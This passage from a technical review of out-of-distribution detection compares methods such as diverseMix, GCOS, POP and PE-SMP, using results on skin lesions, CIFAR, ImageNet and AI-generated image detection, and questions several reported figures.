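Pretraining on a very broad range of images is probably the best practical substitute, because it gives the network features that it would not need for the known classes alone. Li and colleagues found that it generally helps, but part of the benefit may come from pretraining on the outliers themselves. Some of their best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on images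 from across the internet, the linear classifier trained on the outliers had an error of more than 5%.

### Red ink and black ink

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a case where similar outliers are easier to detect than dissimilar ones. A test on near-OOD inputs therefore can't be assumed to give a cautious estimate for everything further away.

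Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, and then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that had them. These outliers are mostly covariate shifts, since the lesion still belongs to a known class. They still matter because diagnostic accuracy was 90.8% on ordinary images but 74.3% on outliers, according to the team's conference slides.

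The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

The study covered 40 detection methods and 7 benchmarks, including chest X-rays and industrial parts. Most methods did worse when the unexpected object differed in colour from the region the classifier relies on. On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's inner features and 1.5 points for methods based on its outputs. CIDER's AUROC fell by 14.7 points, and its score of 48.3% on ink of dissimilar colours was no better than chance.

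The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect. Anthony and colleagues added small squares to X-rays and varied their brightness. When the networks had trained on normal X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell by 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When the networks had trained on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright.

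The 31.5% figure is less reliable. According to the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black. The difference between red and green ink was consistent across 25 trained networks, but all of them were tested on the same few images, so this consistency does not show that the difference would hold for new photographs.

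The researchers also chose the best network layer separately for each type of artefact, so the artefacts count as seen outliers. At some layers the advantage of red ink disappeared. Other comparisons gave smaller differences. Detection was about 13 points better for red ink than for green, purple and black ink together, and for colour charts the Mahalanobis score reached 96.7% on similar colours and 95.4% on dissimilar ones.

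Anthony and colleagues suggest that this happens because some scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, discount directions in which the training embeddings vary a lot. Even a large change of colour along such a direction adds little to the distance. In one layer of the skin network, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but finding those directions required example outliers.

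How different an outlier looks is a poor guide to how easily a detector will catch it. A detector's result on one object may not carry over even to the same kind of object in another colour, so its near-OOD score is not a lower limit on its performance on more distant outliers. Predicting performance better would require tests that vary colour, brightness, texture and shape separately, and even these would cover only the properties that the testers thought to vary.

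## What narrows the gap between seen and unseen outliers?

A remedy is useful if it improves detection of outliers from sources that were absent in training. A small gap alone doesn't show this, because a detector that learned nothing from its training outliers would do equally well on seen and unseen ones. Most studies of remedies test only unseen outliers, so they don't show how much better the detector would have done on seen ones.

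### Why more varied outliers should help

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derived an upper limit on the error of a detector trained with example outliers. The detector h labels every input "known" or "outlier". With probability at least 1 − δ,

error(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + ε(h, h_aux) + sup_{h′ ∈ H_aux} ε(h′, h_ood) + R(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + β

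| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε̂(h) | The detector's error on its M training examples, known inputs and outliers together |
| ε(h, h_aux) | How far it still is from a detector h_aux that is ideal for the training distribution, counting only regions where training and test densities differ |
| sup ε(h′, h_ood) | The shift error: of all the detectors H_aux that are ideal for the training distribution, how often the worst one disagrees at test time with a detector h_ood that is ideal there |
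| R(H) | How well the available detectors H can fit random labels |
| √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) | An allowance for an unlucky training sample, about 0.4% for 100,000 examples and δ = 5% |
| β | Four times the lowest test error that any detector in H can reach |

Training can reduce the first two terms. The shift error depends on which outliers the training data contain.

For example, suppose known inputs lie at the centre of a map, outliers lie equally often to the north, east, south and west, and half of the test inputs are outliers. If all the training outliers are in the east, a detector that rejects only eastern inputs makes no mistakes on the training data, but it accepts three quarters of the test outliers and so mislabels 37.5% of all test inputs. Adding western outliers to the training data rules this detector out, and the worst remaining detector mislabels 25% of test inputs. With training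 outliers from all four sides, the shift error is zero. Adding new kinds of outlier can rule out bad detectors but cannot admit new ones, so the shift error never rises.

This describes the worst case. The trained detector may already reject all four sides, in which case the extra outliers change nothing. The limit is also too loose to predict an error rate. The proof relies on networks of any depth, which can approximate almost any function, to show that an ideal detector exists. Such networks can also fit random labels, so R(H) does not shrink as the training set grows. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues, because the shift error can stay large for any kind of outlier missing from the training data.

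### Ten kinds of outlier or a thousand

Yao and colleagues illustrate the argument with three known classes in a plane. A network trained on outliers from 10 clusters rejected some of the surrounding space, and one trained on outliers from 1,000 clusters rejected much more. No collection of photographs can surround the CIFAR-100 classes as completely as 1,000 clusters can surround three classes in a plane.

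Their test on real images is more informative. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with outliers from a small-image version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Cutting the collection to a tenth of its size while keeping all 1,000 classes made little difference. At that reduced size, cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to 100 made detection clearly worse for every method. The number of images didn't change between these two conditions, so the loss must come from having fewer classes.

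Collecting more kinds is expensive, so the team's method, diverseMix, makes new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones:

x = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

The program draws λ at random from a Beta distribution with parameters α s_i and α s_j, where

s_i = exp(S_i/T) / (exp(S_i/T) + exp(S_j/T))

The network currently gives outlier i the score S_i, which is high if the network still treats the outlier as ID-like. On average λ equals s_i, so the blend gives more weight to the outlier that the network has not yet learned to reject. With T = 10, scores of 12 and 2 give the first outlier an average weight of 73%. Earlier methods blended outliers with known images, whereas diverseMix blends outliers only with each other.

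The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, averaged over six outlier datasets that supplied no training images.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Random colour changes | 4.34 | 14.47 |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

According to the theory, blending works because a blend of two classes belongs to neither, so it adds a new kind of outlier. Colour changes add no new kinds, yet in this table they achieve about three quarters of mixup's gain on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives 8.83% and 24.36% for colour changes, which would make them harmful, so we can't tell from this comparison why blending helps.

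The CIFAR-100 average also overstates how well diverseMix works, because it includes the resized LSUN and iSUN scenes, where the method accepted almost no outliers. OpenOOD excludes the resized LSUN because of its artefacts. The average over the other four datasets is 12.8%, and the figure for Places365 is 26.6%. The result depends on the temperature T too. At T = 1, the FPR95 was 5.43% and 15.62%, hardly better than with unchanged outliers. Yao and colleagues recommend choosing T on separate validation outliers, but they report its effect on the six test datasets. If they chose T = 10 from those results, the test outliers count as seen.

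On ImageNet-200 the training outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes. The figures are in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 85.81 | 82.75 | 88.81 |
| Standard outlier exposure | 85.52 | 86.86 | 90.51 |
| diverseMix | 85.95 | 86.36 | 91.35 |

Outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection by 4.1 points. In tests by Wang and colleagues, using photographs of places as outliers had made detection worse on birds, cars and aircraft. Outlier exposure probably did better here because the 800 outlier classes come from the same collection as the known classes and resemble them. Blending then improved far-OOD detection by 0.8 points but reduced near-OOD detection by 0.5 points.

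DiverseMix adds little training time. Training on CIFAR-100 took 2.20 hours, compared with 1.99 for the same kind of loss without blending and 8.47 for POEM, which searches for the most informative outliers. Accuracy on known classes stayed within about half a percentage point of a network trained without outliers.

The method also worked on text. With film reviews as the known data and Wikipedia articles as the outliers for training, the average FPR95 on four other text collections was 70.1% without training outliers, 20.6% with outlier exposure and 14.3% with diverseMix.

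### Rare skin conditions

Rare diseases provide a natural test of diversity because they are numerous and each supplies only a few images. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26 common skin conditions and treated 199 rarer ones as outliers. They used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for choosing settings and the remaining 65 for testing, so the test conditions were unseen during both training and tuning.

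| Training conditions | Training cases | AUROC on unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1 ± 0.2% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1 ± 0.7% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4 ± 0.7% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7 ± 1.0% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4 ± 1.0% |

The number of cases grew with the number of conditions, so the table cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The first row also uses softmax confidence as its score, while the others use a score that needs training outliers. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more conditions to help. But the last step added only 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, so a plateau near 80% fits the data equally well.

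The choice of loss mattered as much as the supply of outliers. With all 68 conditions, standard outlier exposure reached only 72.9%, barely above training without outliers. One extra class for all the outliers reached 75.6%, and a separate class for each rare condition reached 78.3%. The full method adds a second loss term that rewards the total probability of the outlier classes:

L = −log p_c − λ log Σ_{k ∈ outlier classes} p_k

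This is the loss for an outlier with condition c, with λ = 0.1. At test time the score is the total probability of the 68 outlier classes. An input with an unseen condition might get only 10% for each of five rare conditions, but these add up to a 50% probability of being an outlier. Separate classes also avoid the crowding that Dhamija and colleagues objected to in a single garbage class.

In the network that produced these figures, accuracy on the common conditions rose from 69.1% without outliers to 74.0% with the full method. With three other kinds of pretraining, the full method raised AUROC by about two points over a single outlier class but lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. A larger λ lowered both AUROC and accuracy, and at λ = 1 accuracy fell to 50.5%. Averaging five networks, chosen from a pool of 40, raised AUROC to 83.0% and accuracy to 76.3%, but took five times the computation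 for each patient.

Labelling the data is the main burden. Several dermatologists had to diagnose each case, and the loss requires a label for the rare condition each outlier shows. The study does not test new cases of the 68 training conditions, so the size of the gap between seen and unseen conditions is unknown.

### When a few outliers are enough

Results from anomaly detection seem to contradict this. That field usually has one known class, called normal, and treats everything else as an anomaly. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) took 30 ImageNet classes, treated each in turn as the normal one, and tested against the other 29. The training outliers came from a larger ImageNet collection that excluded the test classes. A plain two-class classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat the previous best AUROC of 91.6%, and it reached 97.7% with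 the full collection.

They compared this classifier with a one-class method, which is in effect a detector with one prototype, fixed at the origin. In its basic form the loss is

L = ‖z‖² for a normal image

L = −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)) for an outlier

The first line pulls normal images towards the origin, and the second pushes outliers away. An outlier at distance 0.5 has a loss of 1.51, and one at distance 2 has a loss of 0.02. The two-class classifier only has to put normal images and outliers on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so the region it accepts as normal can extend without limit.

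To see how much the choice of outliers matters, the researchers trained on a single outlier and searched for the best and the worst one. The table gives the average AUROC (%) for ten classes from each dataset.

| Single training outlier | One-class, CIFAR-10 | Two-class, CIFAR-10 | One-class, ImageNet | Two-class, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 77.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Worst | 43.3 | 31.6 | 39.2 | 26.3 |

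The one-class method did better than the two-class classifier with both the best and the worst outlier, and its results varied less. It still depended heavily on which outlier was used, since the wrong one made it worse than chance. The search that produced the 79.3% ranked outliers by their AUROC on the test images, so someone without the test anomalies could not have found that outlier. For the one-class method, about 32 random outliers did as well as the best single one. The two-class classifier did better than the one-class method with more than about 8 random outliers on CIFAR-10, or 32 on ImageNet.

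A few outliers are enough here, probably because the task is easy. If airplanes are the only normal class, the network can learn something about what an airplane is not from almost any photograph. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, so that many classes were normal and one was anomalous, both methods needed more outliers. That version is closer to OOD detection with a multi-class classifier. More varied outliers also improved results in the original task, although outliers from a single class already worked fairly well.

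Training on random photographs as outliers did little to help detect subtle anomalies. On pictures of damaged industrial parts, increasing the number of these outliers from one to thousands hardly changed the result. Even with the full collection, the one-class method reached an AUROC of about 70%, compared with 99% for a specialised method that used no such outliers.

### Synthetic outliers in embedding space

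A program can also construct outliers from the embeddings of known images, so no one has to collect them. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and samples points from its low-probability outer region. These points surround the class, including on the side that faces the next class.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, restrict the directions. Their method, GCOS, takes the following steps:

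1. For each class, it finds the main directions in which the embeddings vary, up to 90% of the total variance, and sets them aside.
2. It picks a direction v from the rest, in which the class varies little.
3. It starts at the class mean μ and moves to z = μ + a v.
4. It chooses the distance a so that the Mahalanobis distance of z lies between the 95th and the 99th percentile for known images held back from training.

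If a class's embeddings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 3 along the other, GCOS places outliers 2.4 to 3.0 units from the mean along the narrow axis. VOS might also place one 8 units away along the wide axis, where another class may begin. In a two-dimensional projection of a trained network, VOS outliers lay around the edges of the classes and between them, while GCOS outliers lay on the far sides of neighbouring classes. VOS therefore partly moves the boundary between two known classes, whereas GCOS is meant to limit how far each class extends into empty space.

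The percentile limits are meant to keep the outliers from being too easy or too hard, but this works less well in many dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical known image is about 128, made up of small deviations in every direction. GCOS puts the whole deviation into one direction, so an outlier at the 95th percentile lies about 12.5 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Its total distance is only slightly unusual, but no real member of the class would deviate that far in a single direction.

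The training loss separates the energy scores of known images from those of synthetic outliers. The printed formula seems to separate them in the wrong direction for the energy score used at test time, so the code may use the opposite sign.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on outliers that came from the same field as the known images but were not used in training. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. NCIS is a rival method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model.

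| Known images | Outliers | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.35 | 99.55 |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | Other eye diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 75.29 | 79.23 |
| Intact industrial parts | Damaged parts | 94.86 | 80.37 | 96.50 | 95.61 |
| Digits in fixed colours | Same digits, colours swapped | 85.60 | 94.71 | 96.72 | 99.50 |

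The eye-disease result is the most convincing, because the outliers are unknown diseases and the test set is large. GCOS gained 9.5 points there, while VOS gained less than one. On dogs, all three synthetic methods are within 0.3 points of each other, and the test includes only 100 images of known breeds. The coloured digits belong to known classes, so they represent a covariate shift.

Some of the other baselines in the study are hard to believe. On dogs, the largest logit had an AUROC of 58.4%, while the energy score of the network trained without outliers had 88.4%. These two scores usually rank inputs almost identically, so the baselines probably came from different networks or test sets. The comparison with VOS and NCIS may be more reliable, but the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

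GCOS needs no outlier images or image generator, but it sets aside some known images for calibration, which matters for small datasets. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the energy score with p-values that guarantee a rate of false alarms on known images but do not guarantee that the detector will catch outliers. With only about 1,400 training images of dogs, AUROC fell to 50% or below.

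### Prototypes for the unknown

A designer can add a few prototypes that represent all unknown inputs instead of generating thousands of outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called POP that does this. POP fixes all prototypes before training, so those for unknown inputs cannot drift away from the known classes or into them.

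POP places the known classes according to a tree of categories such as WordNet. The distance d_ij between two classes is the height of their lowest shared category, and the cosine between their prototypes is

s_ij = 1 / (d_ij + 1)

A matrix decomposition then finds vectors of length 1 with exactly these cosines. On CIFAR-10, where the largest distance is 3, classes at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 60, 70.5 and 75.5 degrees apart. POP adds two outlier prototypes at a distance of 4, or 78.5 degrees, from every class and from each other.

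An outlier prototype has no training images. It appears in the softmax only as an extra competing class, so training pushes the embeddings of known images away from its direction. In a small demonstration with three classes in a plane, adding one outlier prototype lowered the network's confidence from about 60% to about 30% at the point where the classes meet.

The similarity-boundary loss is a CosFace-style loss whose margin depends on the network's current mistake:

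L = −log [ exp(β(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(β(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(β cos θ_k)) ]

The margin m is zero if the network labels the image correctly. If it predicts class j instead, m = 1 − s_jy. Confusing two classes at distance 1 gives a margin of 0.5, and confusing two at distance 3 gives 0.75.

The loss is meant to penalise serious mistakes more, but the effect on training may be small. Suppose β = 10, the cosine with the correct prototype is 0.4 and the cosine with the only other one is 0.5. The loss is 1.3 without a margin, 6.0 with m = 0.5 and 8.5 with m = 0.75. However, the gradient depends on one minus the probability of the correct class, and that quantity is 0.731, 0.998 and 0.9998 in the three cases, so both margins produce almost the same update. The loss's main effect in this example is to correct every misclassified image at close to full strength.

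The table compares the AUROC, in per cent, of softmax confidence, nearest neighbours, and Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS), which trains on artificial outliers among the embeddings.

| Known classes | Outliers | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | NPOS | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.73 | 89.75 | 88.87 | 91.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 93.95 | 94.41 | 94.82 | 99.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.54 | 76.76 | 75.72 | 76.74 |
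| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 73.54 | 83.67 | 70.96 | 91.29 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 79.92 | 77.24 | 74.19 | 78.09 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 85.91 | 85.36 | 84.67 | 86.82 |
| ImageNet-200 | Plants and animals | 92.67 | 92.57 | 94.75 | 96.09 |

POP is much better than the other methods at rejecting MNIST. Its benefit is less reliable on near-OOD inputs, where it did worse than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and on SSB-hard.

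ImageNet-200 allows a rough comparison with diverseMix because both studies used a ResNet-18 and the same two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Their softmax baselines are nearly equal, at 82.8% and 82.9%. Standard outlier exposure with 800 real classes raised the average to 86.9%, while POP averaged 82.5%. For unfamiliar objects that resemble the known ones, training on real outliers from related classes seems to improve detection in a way that a few fixed directions cannot.

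The ablation shows what each part of POP adds, again as AUROC in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed class weights only | 92.75 | 79.94 |
| With boundary loss | 92.72 | 81.10 |
| With outlier prototypes | 93.67 | 81.62 |
| With both | 94.69 | 84.00 |

The main results give 96.09% for the full method on CIFAR-10, not 94.69%, so that column is uncertain. The outlier prototypes add between one and three points. Replacing the category tree with randomly oriented prototypes at right angles to each other had a much larger effect, lowering AUROC to 90.48% on CIFAR-10 and 74.44% on CIFAR-100. The arrangement of the known classes therefore matters more than the outlier prototypes. This result is also evidence against spreading classes as widely as possible, since the random prototypes were further apart than those from the tree.

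Gong and colleagues chose the number and distance of the outlier prototypes for CIFAR-10 by trying 16 combinations and keeping the best. If they compared the combinations on the test datasets, the outliers in those datasets count as seen. More outlier prototypes generally made the results worse.

POP requires a category tree but no outlier data. In the paper's timing test on CIFAR-10, training POP took 9 seconds, compared with 22 for VOS and 65 for NPOS. Scoring the test images took 5.5 seconds, compared with 107 for NPOS, which has to search for nearest neighbours.

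### Broad features and unseen image generators

Another remedy is to start from a network already trained on a much wider range of images. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They compared each test image's similarity to two captions, "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". Without any training images for the task, this method reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. CLIP had probably seen many of the anomalous classes during pretraining, so these are not clearly unseen outliers.

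The same approach matters for security. New image generators appear constantly, and a detector of AI-generated images has to recognise the output of those released after its training. Real images are the known inputs, fakes from the training generator are seen outliers, and fakes from any other generator are unseen outliers.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a detector called PE-SMP on fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. A large pretrained network, the Perception Encoder, turns each image into a vector q of length 1, and its weights stay fixed. The program groups 4,096 training images into 16 clusters with centres c_i, which represent different kinds of image content. Each cluster gets two prototypes, one on either side of its centre:

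r_i = normalise(c_i − e_i) for real images

f_i = normalise(c_i + e_i) for fakes

The offset e_i combines a part that all clusters share with a part of its own, and training adjusts both. A small extra network may turn q by up to 30 degrees, giving z. The score is

s = Σ_i g_i [angle(z, r_i) − angle(z, f_i)]

and the detector calls the image fake if s is zero or more. The weights g_i are a softmax of 8 times the cosines between q and the cluster centres. If q has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.5 with the other 15, that cluster gets 42% of the weight.

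Guo and colleagues based the design on a comparison, within each of 1,000 image classes, of the average embedding of real pictures with that of fakes. The shift from real to fake pointed in a partly similar direction across classes, and the rest of the shift was more alike among related classes, such as different birds. According to Lee and Kang's formula, this shared direction should help a fitted detector on new outliers. But all the fakes came from the same generator, so the comparison shows that the direction carries over to new image content, and only the tests can show whether it carries over to new generators.

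PE-SMP's results on the GenImage benchmark suggest that it narrows the gap between seen and unseen generators. The benchmark has one subset from the training generator and seven from others, and PE-SMP's overall accuracy was 98.62%. Even if its accuracy on the training generator was 100%, it must average at least 98.4% on the other seven, so the gap is at most 1.6 points.

However, GenImage is an easy benchmark, and the rival detector PGC reached 99.62% on it. The other six benchmarks contain newer generators or images collected from social media, and PE-SMP averaged 97.0% on them. No rival averaged more than about 73% over all seven. If PGC was tested on all seven, it averaged at most 69% on the other six, so a nearly perfect score on GenImage is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

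Much of PE-SMP's success may come from the pretrained encoder. Earlier work found that a simple linear classifier on the same encoder's features works well on unseen generators. Guo and colleagues report that their prototypes improved average accuracy with all five pretrained encoders they tried, which suggests that the prototypes contribute separately. The encoder may also have learned from generated images already circulating online, in which case some of the "unseen" generators were not new to the whole system.

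Only the prototypes and the small extra network need training, which one GPU can handle, but every test image must still pass through the large encoder. Like the softmax, the score uses only differences, so PE-SMP can label an image real or fake but cannot reject one that resembles neither.
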